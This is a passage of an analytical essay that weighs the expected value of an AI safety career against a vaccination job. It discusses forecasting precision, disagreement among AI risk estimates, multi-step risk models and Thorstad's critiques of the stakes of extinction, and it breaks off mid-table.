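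Hassan hadn't considered harm, and asked whether it would be enough to assume a 90% chance that research lowers the risk by 10% per doubling and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. That averages to a reduction of 8% per doubling, so including harm reduces the value by only a fifth. But the result depends heavily on the assumed proportions. The expected value is zero if harm is as likely as benefit and equally large, or if harm has only a 10% chance but is nine times as large. Another commenter pointed to a model by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Under its default settings, a small AI safety project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it has one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. If good and bad effects are equally large, the expected value is 40% of what it would be if every effect were good.

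Even if the estimate exceeds the alternative by a factor of five, or of a thousand, that gives no reassurance to someone who doubts whether the work helps at all. Replacing the 0.75% with Samotsvety's 25% makes both the benefit of good research and the damage done by bad research 33 times larger, so the expected value moves further from zero but keeps its sign. Increasing the number of people at stake has the same effect.

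Dickens was unsure how to put harm into the model. He thought it was more important to first have a theory of why past safety work had been harmful and a plan for avoiding the same result, and he wrote that nobody should start a career in AI safety without them. This can be more useful than better estimates of the other inputs. Suppose 60% of the jobs in the field do good and 40% do an equal amount of harm. The expected value of a job chosen at random is then 20% of the value of a good one. If a student can recognise and avoid half of the harmful jobs, three quarters of the remaining jobs do good, and the expected value rises to 50%. That is two and a half times as high, even though she has learned nothing more about the chance of a catastrophe.

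But she would have to recognise the harmful jobs before taking one, and experienced people disagree about which they are. In a discussion under *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, the person who made the estimates expected some researchers' work to do more harm than good, but added that "everyone seems to disagree on whose work exactly".

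## What forecasting tournaments show about the precision of probability estimates

Hassan based his estimate of the risk from AI on what a group of forecasters supposedly believed. People who refuse to multiply might object that even a good forecaster's figure is a guess, and that stating it to the nearest percentage point is false precision. Many foreign-policy analysts take the same view of forecasts about wars and elections. But researchers can check those forecasts after a few months, which they can't do with forecasts of extinction.

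### What rounding costs

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a force of Cuban exiles about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. Their written advice to President Kennedy was that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Analysts who prefer such phrases often say that world politics is too complex for finer distinctions. If they are right, numerical forecasts shouldn't become less accurate when they are rounded to be as coarse as the phrases.

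Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts came from 1,832 volunteers, who answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

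The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin, and rescored them. With three bins, which correspond to low, medium and high confidence, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. Seven bins are about as fine as the verbal scales that American intelligence agencies recommend.

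The table shows how much worse the Brier score became on the median question.

| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Only the 0.2% was too small to distinguish from chance. The superforecasters, the project's top 2% each year, lost the most. Their scores were already very low, so even a small absolute increase was a large percentage increase.

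The researchers also estimated how many bins a forecaster could use before the loss from rounding became undetectable. The average superforecaster could use 11.3, which makes each bin about nine percentage points wide. Over many questions, rounding superforecasters' estimates more coarsely than this lost some of the information in them. This doesn't mean that their estimates are within nine points of the truth, because nobody can observe the true probability of a single event.

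Forecasters who had an hour of training, worked in teams or answered more questions could usefully divide the probability scale into more bins. The effect of answering more questions may be partly statistical, since small losses of accuracy are easier to detect in a larger sample. Education and numeracy made little difference once Friedman and colleagues took overall accuracy into account. Someone who feels unable to give useful probabilities can therefore probably improve with practice, at least on questions that provide feedback.

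On average, the volunteers made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate at both the shorter and longer horizons in the data, but no question ran for decades, and every question had an answer that a judge could record. The study is good evidence against the general claim that precise probabilities are meaningless in complicated human affairs, but it doesn't show that anyone can estimate the probability of extinction to within a few percentage points, or to within a factor of ten.

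### Small probabilities are hard to score

Many estimates of existential risk fall in the lowest of the seven bins, which runs from 0 to 14%. Rounding every forecast in that bin to 7% improved the median score for all forecasters by about 0.5%, but worsened the mean score by 3.4%. It worsened the median score for superforecasters by 32%. Distinguishing among low probabilities therefore made the best forecasters much more accurate but did little for most people's accuracy.

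Even a superforecaster's record is little evidence of how large their relative errors are at very low probabilities, because such errors barely change the Brier score. If the true probability of an event is 0.1%, forecasting 1% worsens the expected score by 0.009², or about 0.00008. If the true probability is 53%, forecasting 50% worsens it by 0.0009, about eleven times as much. Yet the first error would distort an estimate of stakes times probability far more, because it is off by a factor of ten.

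It takes many questions to show that forecasts of 1% are too high. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens even if every forecast is right. We would need about 300 such events, none of which happened, to reject the 1% forecasts at the usual 5% significance level.

*Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, an online essay, proposes measuring precision in bits instead of percentage points. One way to do this is to count each doubling of the odds as one bit. Going from 50% to 53% is then a change of about 0.17 bits, while going from 1% to 4% is about two bits. This kind of scale suits a probability that will be multiplied by the stakes.

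### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament about dangers to humanity over the next century, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on the risks or related subjects. The participants deliberated in four stages over four months, according to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which mistakenly swaps the two group sizes.

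Forecasters can't be paid after correctly predicting human extinction, so besides paying for accuracy, the tournament rewarded people for giving reasons that made other participants' forecasts more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, the hope was that teams competing for money would combine the experts' knowledge of the subjects with the superforecasters' skill at forecasting and agree on good estimates.

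In one forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 3%. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reported that the disagreement about AI was the largest, and that beliefs converged very little over months of debate, in which the participants wrote millions of words. The paper called it a puzzle that the participants failed to persuade each other even though they were paid to do so.

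The medians differ by 2.6 percentage points, or a factor of about eight. At least one of them is wrong by a factor of 2.8 or more, because even a figure midway between them on a logarithmic scale differs from each by that much. The participants had spent months with the other side's arguments, so unfamiliarity with those arguments doesn't explain the gap.

A good forecasting record isn't enough to decide which group to believe. The superforecasters had proved their accuracy over short periods, and nobody has a comparable record on extinction. Samotsvety's members also have good records, yet the group's estimate of 25% for an AI catastrophe is about 66 times the superforecasters' median. Some of the difference may come from how each group defines a catastrophe.

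### Less than three points, or a factor of eight

If one person's career would remove a millionth of the risk of extinction from AI (an invented figure), her work would save about 30 lives in expectation at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and 240 at the experts' 3%, counting only the eight billion people now alive. The nurse's vaccination job in the first section was worth 82 lives, so the choice between the two careers depends on which group is right, even though their estimates differ by less than three percentage points.

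The disagreement matters less if she can remove much more or much less of the risk.

| Share of the risk she removes | Lives saved at 0.38% | Lives saved at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 3 | 24 |
| 1 in 1 million | 30 | 240 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 304 | 2,400 |

With either figure, the vaccination job is better in the top row and worse in the bottom row. She should find out which row she is in before trying to settle a dispute that 169 people couldn't settle in four months. A tenfold error in her estimate of her own share of the work can matter more than the whole disagreement between the groups.

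If she is in the middle row, she can still decide without knowing who is right. The two jobs are equally good when the risk is about 1.03%. If either the superforecasters' median or the experts' is right, the AI job comes out ahead as long as she gives the experts at least a 25% chance of being right. If she gives each group a 50% chance, the risk is 1.69% and the AI job is worth about 135 lives. This assumes that her share of the remaining risk is the same in both cases. It may not be, for example if the superforecasters' figure is low because they expect other people to solve the problem anyway.

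*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises a different objection to using such figures. It argues that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that nobody has justified any specific probability well enough to persuade the people the policies would burden. The essay accepts that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. The argument about legitimacy doesn't apply to a person choosing her own career, because she doesn't have to justify her choice to the public as a state must justify a law, but the objection that the figures lack a good basis still applies.

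### Looking for evidence that would narrow the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project from April and May 2023 that tried to find out why people disagree so much about AI. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how common each view is.

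A project like this can help someone choosing a career if it finds a question that will be settled soon and whose answer would change the estimates. In an invented example, a sceptic puts the risk at 0.4% and a worried expert puts it at 3%. They find a question that will be settled within three years, such as whether AI systems will have carried out long research projects unaided by then.

| | Sceptic | Worried expert |
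|---|---|---|
| Chance that the event happens | 10% | 50% |
| Risk if it happens | 2% | 5% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.22% | 1% |

Their estimates start out 7.5 times apart. If the event happens, the gap shrinks to a factor of 2.5, and if it doesn't, to a factor of 4.5. It shrinks either way because part of the disagreement was about the event itself.

A reader who trusted the two experts equally would start by estimating the risk at 1.7%. If the event happens, she should raise her estimate to 4.5%, partly because both experts would raise theirs and partly because the worried expert had thought the event five times as likely as the sceptic had. If it doesn't happen, she should lower her estimate to 0.5%. Near-term forecasts can provide evidence about long-term risks, but only to the extent that the long-term estimates depend on them. If the sceptic had expected the event and thought it harmless,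 the reader would have learned very little from it.

### Lewis's proposal to state how far an estimate might move

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends that people who are unsure of a probability give their best estimate exactly, rather than writing "roughly 10%" or "fairly unlikely" when they mean 12%, and add how far it would probably move with more thought or evidence. In his example, a person might give a 12% chance of the United Nations declaring a famine in South Sudan this year, and say that five more hours of work would probably move the figure by six points.

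An estimate is resilient if new information is unlikely to change it much. Lewis contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether it is before noon in a town you have never heard of. You might say 50% to both. Studying the coin will hardly change your answer, but a few seconds on the internet will move the other answer close to 0 or 100%. Readers who saw only "roughly 50%" for the town wouldn't know that the answer was so easy to find.

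Rounding can also cause errors later in a calculation. If someone evaluating famine relief rounds the 12% to 10%, every figure that depends on it becomes a sixth too low. The errors from several rounded inputs can add up to a much larger one. The reader also couldn't recover the original figures.

Lewis, drawing on the study by Friedman and colleagues and a related paper, notes that rounding forecasts to the nearest ten points made superforecasters detectably less accurate, but not other forecasters. Sceptics might conclude that ordinary forecasters lose nothing when they round, but Lewis thinks they probably lost accuracy too, by an amount too small for the test to detect. Rounding estimates to arbitrary numbers is unlikely to help if the estimates contain any information. This argument is convincing in general, but the mixed results for forecasts under 14% show that some people's small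 probabilities may contain very little information to lose.

In practice, a listener may ignore the second half of Lewis's formula. One reader worried that somebody in a pub who hears "12.4%" will assume the speaker is an expert, because only an expert would seem able to be so exact. Lewis replied that if listeners will fix on whatever number they hear, the speaker might as well give their best estimate. He agreed that rounding is sometimes better when the stakes are low or the listener would misunderstand. Somebody choosing her own career has no such listener, so she has little reason to round before she finishes calculating.

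Another reader's objection was more fundamental. If you can't explain why the figure is 12% and not 11% or 13%, you have no justification for it, and perhaps you should hold an imprecise probability, which is a range instead of one number. Lewis's proposal doesn't require imprecise probabilities. Someone who says "30 to 50%" can mean "I would probably end up somewhere in this range if I thought about it for longer", and can still have a single best estimate to multiply. But if they mean that no number in the range is a better estimate than any other, they have no single number to multiply.

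If she does have a single estimate, it has to be consistent with the changes she expects. Suppose she puts a risk at 4% and expects more research to either double or halve her estimate. If she thinks these are equally likely, her expected future estimate is 5%, so her estimate should already be 5%. To stay at 4%, she has to think halving is twice as likely as doubling.

She can also use the resilience of her estimate to decide whether more research is worth the time. Suppose she thinks her chance of averting extinction is 1 in 50 million. With eight billion people at stake, the job would save an expected 160 lives, compared with 82 for the vaccination job. She expects a month of research either to triple her estimate, with probability 1/4, or to cut it to a third, with probability 3/4.

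- Without the research, she takes the extinction job, worth 160 lives.
- If the research goes well, she takes the same job, now worth 480 lives.
- If it goes badly, the job is worth only 53 lives, so she takes the vaccination job.

With the research, the expected value is 0.25 × 480 + 0.75 × 82, or about 181 lives. The month of research is worth about 21 lives in expectation. If her chance had been 1 in 100,000 and equally uncertain, the job would have been worth at least 27,000 lives whatever she found, so the research couldn't have changed her choice.

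But an estimate can be resilient and still wrong. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament hardly changed their estimates after months of argument, and their group medians still differed eightfold. An estimate may stay the same because the evidence for it is strong, or because little further evidence is available. Lewis's other suggestion, to state how far your estimate might be from a better forecaster's, helps more here. For example, you could say "12%" and add that the median superforecaster's answer could be anywhere from 0 to 45%. For extinction, though, it isn't clear who the better forecaster is.

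### Multiplying six uncertain steps

People often estimate the risk from AI by breaking it into steps that must all happen and multiplying their probabilities. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used six steps and estimated about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to about 10%. The following year Bates argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that such calculations hide how likely the risk is to be very low. Bates wrote the essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes for changing its views on AI. The fund's own estimate was 15%.

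Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's model, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. The average answers were:

- 97% that people have strong incentives to build and use such systems;
- 73% that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive;
- 63% that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task (Bates wanted only the risk from AI that is out of control);
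- 85% that the AI gets the chance to do a lot of damage;
- 57% that it goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity;
- 87% that this is an existential catastrophe.

Their product is 18.7%. When the respondents estimated the whole risk directly, their average was 23.2%.

Bates then made 5,000 random combinations of the respondents' answers for the six steps, following the approach Sandberg and colleagues had taken to the factors of the Drake equation. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure, a kind of average calculated from odds, was 1.6%.

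The results bunch at the low end because one low step makes the product low, and no other step can raise it again. If four of the six steps are at 60% and one is at 10%, the product is at most 1.3%, even if the last step is certain. Suppose instead that each of the six steps is equally likely to be 20% or 100%. Each step then averages 60%, so the mean of the product is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. But the median is only 0.8%, and 89% of the combinations are below the mean. A third of the mean comes from the one combination in 64 in which every step is at 100%.

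Critics accepted that a typical result is much lower than the mean, but disputed that decisions should be based on it. One imagined a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose, where your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Your overall chance is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. Bates's way of averaging the odds gives a chance of only about 9%, which would lead you to turn down a good bet. Bates agreed that the choice of average was crucial to whether the fund should change its betting odds, but only weakly preferred the one in the essay, and cared more that people looked at the whole range of results.

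The same critic calculated that the ordinary mean of Bates's simulated results was 9.65%. With independent draws, that mean should equal the product of the six steps' means. The averages in Bates's survey multiply to 18.7%, so they were probably not ordinary means. Taking the geometric mean of the odds would explain the difference. For example, the ordinary mean of 50% and 99% is 74.5%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 91%. If the survey averages were calculated this way, part of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% came from the choice of average rather than the spread of opinion. Anyone maximising expected value would use something near 9.65%, about six times Bates's headline figure.

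Drawing each step separately also loses the connections between one person's answers. Someone who thinks safe AI is hard to build may also think dangerous AI is hard to contain. Suppose half of the respondents give each of six steps 90% and the other half give each step 30%. Each person's product is either 53% or 0.07%, and the average is about 27%. If we mix their answers at random, the average product is 4.7%, and most of the combinations are ones that nobody in the survey believed.

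The result also depends on which steps are included, and Bates acknowledged the objection that anyone can lower it by adding more uncertain steps. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) criticises a related model in which humanity has several layers of protection against AI and dies only if all of them fail. He argues that if we have no idea how likely each layer is to fail, the probability of doom is higher than it first seems, because of how the layers are related. Surveying more people about the steps wouldn't solve either problem.

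The spread of results matters to someone choosing a career if her work would help more in some situations than in others. The critic of Bates's average compared several ways of describing a 10% risk. One was an equal chance that the risk is 19% or 1%. Another was a 10% chance that it is 99.1% and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%. If the career she chooses would remove a thousandth of the risk in every case, it lowers the overall risk by 0.01 percentage points on either description. But if nobody can reduce the 99.1% risk, her work helps only when the risk is 0.1%, and the reduction is about a hundred times smaller, even though the average risk is still 10%.

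## The dispute over how much is at stake in human extinction

The superforecasters and experts disagreed about the risk from AI by a factor of eight, but estimates of the stakes differ by far more. Extinction would kill the eight billion people now alive and prevent all future lives. The number of future lives lost depends on how long humanity would have lasted and how large its population would have been. One well-known estimate is 10⁵² (a 1 followed by 52 zeros).

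The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a much smaller figure in a 2013 paper. He supposed that a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and that each lives for 100 years, which makes 10¹⁶ future lives. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) was worth at least as much as saving 100 million people. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, starts from Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² lives, which allows for space settlement and for minds that run on computers. With that figure, the same reduction would save 10⁴⁴ lives in expectation.

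If only people now alive count, a job aimed at preventing extinction matches the nurse's vaccination job, worth 82 lives, when it has a 1 in 98 million chance of making the difference. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a chance of about 1 in 120 trillion is enough. Someone who uses Bostrom's figures needs a reason to accept them, but she hardly needs to estimate her chance, because even a thousandfold error in it is unlikely to change the ranking. Whether such tiny chances should count at all is a separate question.

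David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks estimates of the stakes are too high by many orders of magnitude. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he accepts for the sake of argument that more happy lives are better and that we should maximise expected value, and disputes only the arithmetic.

### Surviving one century or ten million

Bostrom's calculation treats a 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk as a 10⁻⁸ chance of gaining all 10¹⁶ lives. That is correct only if humanity, having avoided one catastrophe, avoids every other one for ten million centuries. If each century carries a risk r, the chance of lasting that long is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For this chance to reach even 10⁻⁸, r has to fall to about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad prints 1.6, but his formula gives 1.8.) Many people concerned about existential risk put the risk for this century at 15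 to 20%, about 100,000 times higher. Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction is enormous.

This conclusion goes too far. Bostrom's product is right only if later centuries are very safe, but the person who reduces today's risk doesn't have to make them safe. Suppose humanity would have a 50% chance of lasting a billion years if it survived this century. Lowering this century's risk by 2 in 100 million would then raise the chance of lasting that long by 1 in 100 million. The value of lowering today's risk therefore depends on how dangerous later centuries will be anyway, which the product leaves out.

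### Why the level of risk cancels out

Thorstad puts later dangers into the calculation in *High risk, low reward*, using a model he credits to Toby Ord. Every century is worth v and carries the same risk of extinction r, and nothing after extinction has any value. Let W be the expected value of the future. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and faces the same prospects as before, which are again worth W. So

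W = (1 − r)(v + W), which gives W = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v + W, which equals v/r. The gain is therefore

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

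Because the starting level of risk cancels out, halving this century's risk adds half a century's value, whether that risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating the risk entirely for this century adds only one century's value.

In this model, a higher estimate of the risk doesn't strengthen the case for reducing it, although Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) pointed out that people often assume it does. A higher r raises the chance of making the difference, f × r, but lowers the stakes, v/r, by the same factor. If a pessimist puts the risk at 20% and an optimist puts it at 0.1%, combining the pessimist's risk with the optimist's stakes, the mistake described in the first section, gives an answer 200 times too high. Hassan avoided this mistake by allowing for other dangers when estimating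 the number of future births.

This result is partly good news for someone troubled by rough estimates. She doesn't have to know whether the risk is 0.38% or 25% as long as she can estimate the share of it that she would remove. If a century holds about ten billion lives, work against extinction matches the vaccination job when it removes about 1 part in 120 million of this century's risk. The newcomer in the first section lowered a remaining risk of 7% by 1 in 100,000, or about 1 part in 7,000 of that risk. That is worth about 1.4 million lives, which is far fewer than Bostrom's figures would give but far more than the 82 from the vaccination job.

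Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may still be valuable, but not astronomically so. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he said he doesn't think existential risk is very high, and he doesn't think the projects donors fund to reduce it are particularly effective. In his own model, only the second belief counts against working on one of those projects.

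The result is higher if the value of each century grows over time, but mainly when risk is low. Suppose the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one, the hundredth a hundred times as much, and so on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half as much as the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and 50 times as much if it is 0.2%. Lowering risk permanently doesn't raise the result much either. With constant value and a risk of 20%, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century adds only five ninths of a century's value.

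### The other dangers in a biosecurity estimate

The same problem affects estimates of the value of reducing a single risk. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie calculated the cost per year of life saved if $250 billion were spent on biosecurity. They assumed that the spending would lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%, and that Earth's population would otherwise be ten billion for a million years. Thorstad repeated the calculation with other extinction risks included. The table uses one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three ranges for the biological risk, 1.6 to 80 in a million per century.

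| Assumptions | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | $31 to $1,600 |
| Total extinction risk of 20% per century | $12,500 to $625,000 |
| The same, but the spending helps only this century | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| Total risk of 1%, and the spending helps only this century | $3,000 to $150,000 |

Thorstad's benchmark for good global health programmes is about $100 per year of life. Only the lower end of the original estimate is below that. But the ranking also depends on the size of the biological risk. With the highest of the three risk ranges, which starts at 0.5% per century, the assumptions in the last row give a cost of $50 or less. So the correction can remove most of the claimed value without settling whether reducing biological risk is a better use of money than global health.

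### How many people the future would hold

Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ assumes that the population stays at a billion. Larger estimates usually multiply the number of people a region could support by the time humanity might spend there. Thorstad took several of these and added a constant extinction risk.

| Scenario | Lives without extinction risk | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.1% per century |
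|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁹ | 10¹² |
| Solar system (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²² |
| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁸ |

Constant risk removes most of the lives in every row, but the galactic figures remain enormous, partly because Thorstad spread the lives evenly over time to be generous to his opponents. This puts 10²⁵ people in the first century. Anyone who uses the galactic rows has to explain how humanity grows from eight billion people to 10²⁵ before going extinct.

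Thorstad also objects that the number of people a place could hold is a poor forecast of how many will live there. The world's fertility rate has fallen from more than five births per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and in many countries the rate is well below the level that keeps a population stable. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if the world's rate settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no extinction risk. MacAskill estimated 5 × 10¹⁶ future people for an Earth with a population of ten billion.

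This projection extends a trend of a few decades over many centuries. The trend could reverse if groups that have large families came to make up most of the population, or if technology made raising children much easier. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling even in the groups where it is highest, and that washing machines and shorter working hours didn't stop the decline. These points are good reasons to doubt that humanity will fill every place it could live in, but weaker reasons to expect the population to shrink forever.

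If the projection is right, the stakes are about four times the present population, and the existential-risk job saves more lives in expectation than the vaccination job once the chance of making the difference exceeds roughly 1 in 400 million. Even this low estimate of the stakes is above eight billion lives, so someone whose chance is better than 1 in 98 million can compare the two jobs without settling the argument about future people.

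Even with faster growth, the case for preventing extinction depends on low later risk. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, humanity begins settling the stars in a thousand years, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light. Spending a million dollars to raise the chance of surviving until then beats spending it on global health if the later extinction risk is below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad assumed instead that settlers would spend a thousand years developing each new planet before moving on to a star five light-years away, which lowered the threshold to 0.145% per century.

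### If the danger soon passes

Bostrom's defenders can reject the assumption that risk stays constant. Under the time of perils hypothesis, risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Supporters of this hypothesis often quote the astronomer Carl Sagan, who believed that humanity had gained the power to destroy itself before gaining the wisdom to handle that power.

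Suppose that the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and s in every century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f still raises the chance of surviving it by f × r, but survival is now worth more because it might lead to the safe period. The gain becomes

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term comes from the dangerous centuries and is always less than f × v. The second term is the value of the safe period multiplied by the extra chance of reaching it. The table shows the value, in centuries, of a 10% cut in this century's risk when r is 20%.

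| Risk after the danger passes | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% per century | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% per century | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% per century | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

With constant risk, the answer would be 0.1 everywhere. (In one place the text of *High risk, low reward* gives 160 for two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but its formula and table give 16.) The dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces that chance every day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

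Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting the danger to pass unconvincing. One is that greater international unity would make humanity care about everyone's safety instead of one nation's. But that would make safety at most about twenty times as important to a country with 5% of the world's people, and less than seven times as important to India or China, which each have more than 15%. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which people gain less from extra consumption as they grow richer and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the risks from AI and engineered pandemics come from technology. It also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, whereas each country would prefer to let others pay.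 Safety research can also create risks, since anyone able to deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also deflect one towards it.

Thorstad leaves aside the suggestion that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by managing all the other risks. That is a large omission for somebody considering a career in AI safety. His objections show that the hypothesis lacks good support, but not that it is false.

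### Whether a 1% chance is enough

The philosopher Richard Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that if there is a 1% chance that the stakes are extremely high, the expected stakes are extremely high too, whatever the other 99% of possibilities look like. To show that the expected stakes are low, one would have to show that the high-stakes hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely, not just inconclusive or probably false.

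A reader had made a similar point in response to a blog post in which Thorstad criticized Bostrom. The reader imagined ten centuries with a 10% extinction risk each, followed by a risk of one in a million per century, and an action that cuts this century's risk by 1 part in 100 million. With a billion people per century, as in Bostrom's scenario, the action saves about 390,000 lives in expectation. The reader calculated 1.4 million, which doesn't follow from these inputs. The reader gave the model at least a 5% chance of being right, which leaves about 19,000 lives. If risk stays constant, the same action is worth f × v, or ten lives.

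The vaccination job's 82 lives lie between those results. The action against extinction comes out ahead if this version of the time of perils has more than about a 1 in 5,400 chance of being true. It therefore comes out ahead at either 1% or 5%, but not at one in a trillion, so it matters whether a figure that low is just as plausible.

Thorstad thinks it could. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, from December 2025, he criticises people who defend an implausible claim by giving it a modest probability without new evidence. Anyone can name a scenario with enormous stakes, such as his "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He argues that most strong claims about the distant future must have very low probabilities, because there are countless such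 claims and many are incompatible. The time of perils hypothesis also combines the claims that risk is very high now, that it will fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and that it will then stay low for a million years or more. He sees no obvious reason to put the chance of all this near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

He also warns that repeating the move quickly shrinks the expected stakes. Suppose the stakes are 10¹⁶ lives, but only if three doubtful claims are all true, and each has an independent 1% chance. The expected stakes are then 10¹⁰ lives, not much more than the number of people now alive. An estimate of 10⁵² lives can be discounted far more and still be enormous. Bentham's Bulldog gives that figure a 0.01% chance of being right and still calculates that lowering extinction risk by 1 in 10²⁰ would create an expected 10²⁸ lives. But the 10⁵² figure depends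 on more doubtful claims than 10¹⁶ does. Some of the claims support each other, though. A civilisation spread across many stars would have more people and would also be harder to destroy, so multiplying separate probabilities for a large population and a low risk could make the result too small.

Chappell replied under Thorstad's essay that his 1% was meant to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade people who think the chance is negligible. He doesn't find the time of carols remotely as credible as the time of perils. People generally want to avoid extinction and will keep trying to, while hardly anyone wants endless carols, and that is at least one good reason to treat the two differently. It makes the extreme comparison unfair, but it doesn't establish how likely the time of perils is. When a reader asked a critic of Thorstad why he or she had chosen 5% in *Extinction risk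 and longtermism*, the critic answered, "Just my subjective judgement".

Risk might also decline gradually. A reader of Chappell's post first objected that a very long future requires absurd confidence that distant centuries will be safe, then withdrew the objection because the risk would only have to fall in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived. But a decline at that rate makes less difference than it seems to. If the risk is 1/5 this century, 1/6 in the next, 1/7 in the one after, and so on for a billion years, the expected future is about 58 centuries, compared with four at a constant 20%. Cutting this century's risk is then worth about 15 times f × v. The stakes become astronomical only if risk falls faster or the value of each century grows.

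Chappell argues that when we can't estimate the stakes, we should average over the possibilities, and the largest ones then dominate. Thorstad gives the high-stakes possibilities a very low probability unless there are arguments for a higher one. He adds that if earlier estimates overlooked three important considerations, there are probably others that nobody has noticed, so we may have no idea how much reducing extinction risk is worth. Chappell is right about how averages work, but averaging doesn't determine whether the high-stakes model deserves a probability of 1% or 10⁻¹⁵. Someone who removes 1 part in 100 million of the risk has to answer that question, but the newcomer who removes 1 part in 7,000 doesn't, at least when comparing her work with the vaccination job, because her work comes out far ahead even if risk never falls.

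### Several risks at once

Other dangers also matter when choosing between careers that each aim to prevent a different catastrophe. *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* supposes that AI has a 0.9 chance of ending the world, biological risk 0.1 and asteroids 0.01. The risks are independent, so their probabilities needn't add up to one. Humanity survives only if it avoids all three:

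0.1 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.0891, or about 8.9%.

If a person lowers one risk from p to p − d, the chance of surviving that risk rises from 1 − p to 1 − p + d. This multiplies the overall chance of survival by 1 + d/(1 − p), so the best career is the one with the highest d/(1 − p). Suppose she is five times as good at reducing the other two risks as at reducing the risk from AI (the reductions are invented).

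| Risk | Probability | Her reduction | Increase in the chance of survival |
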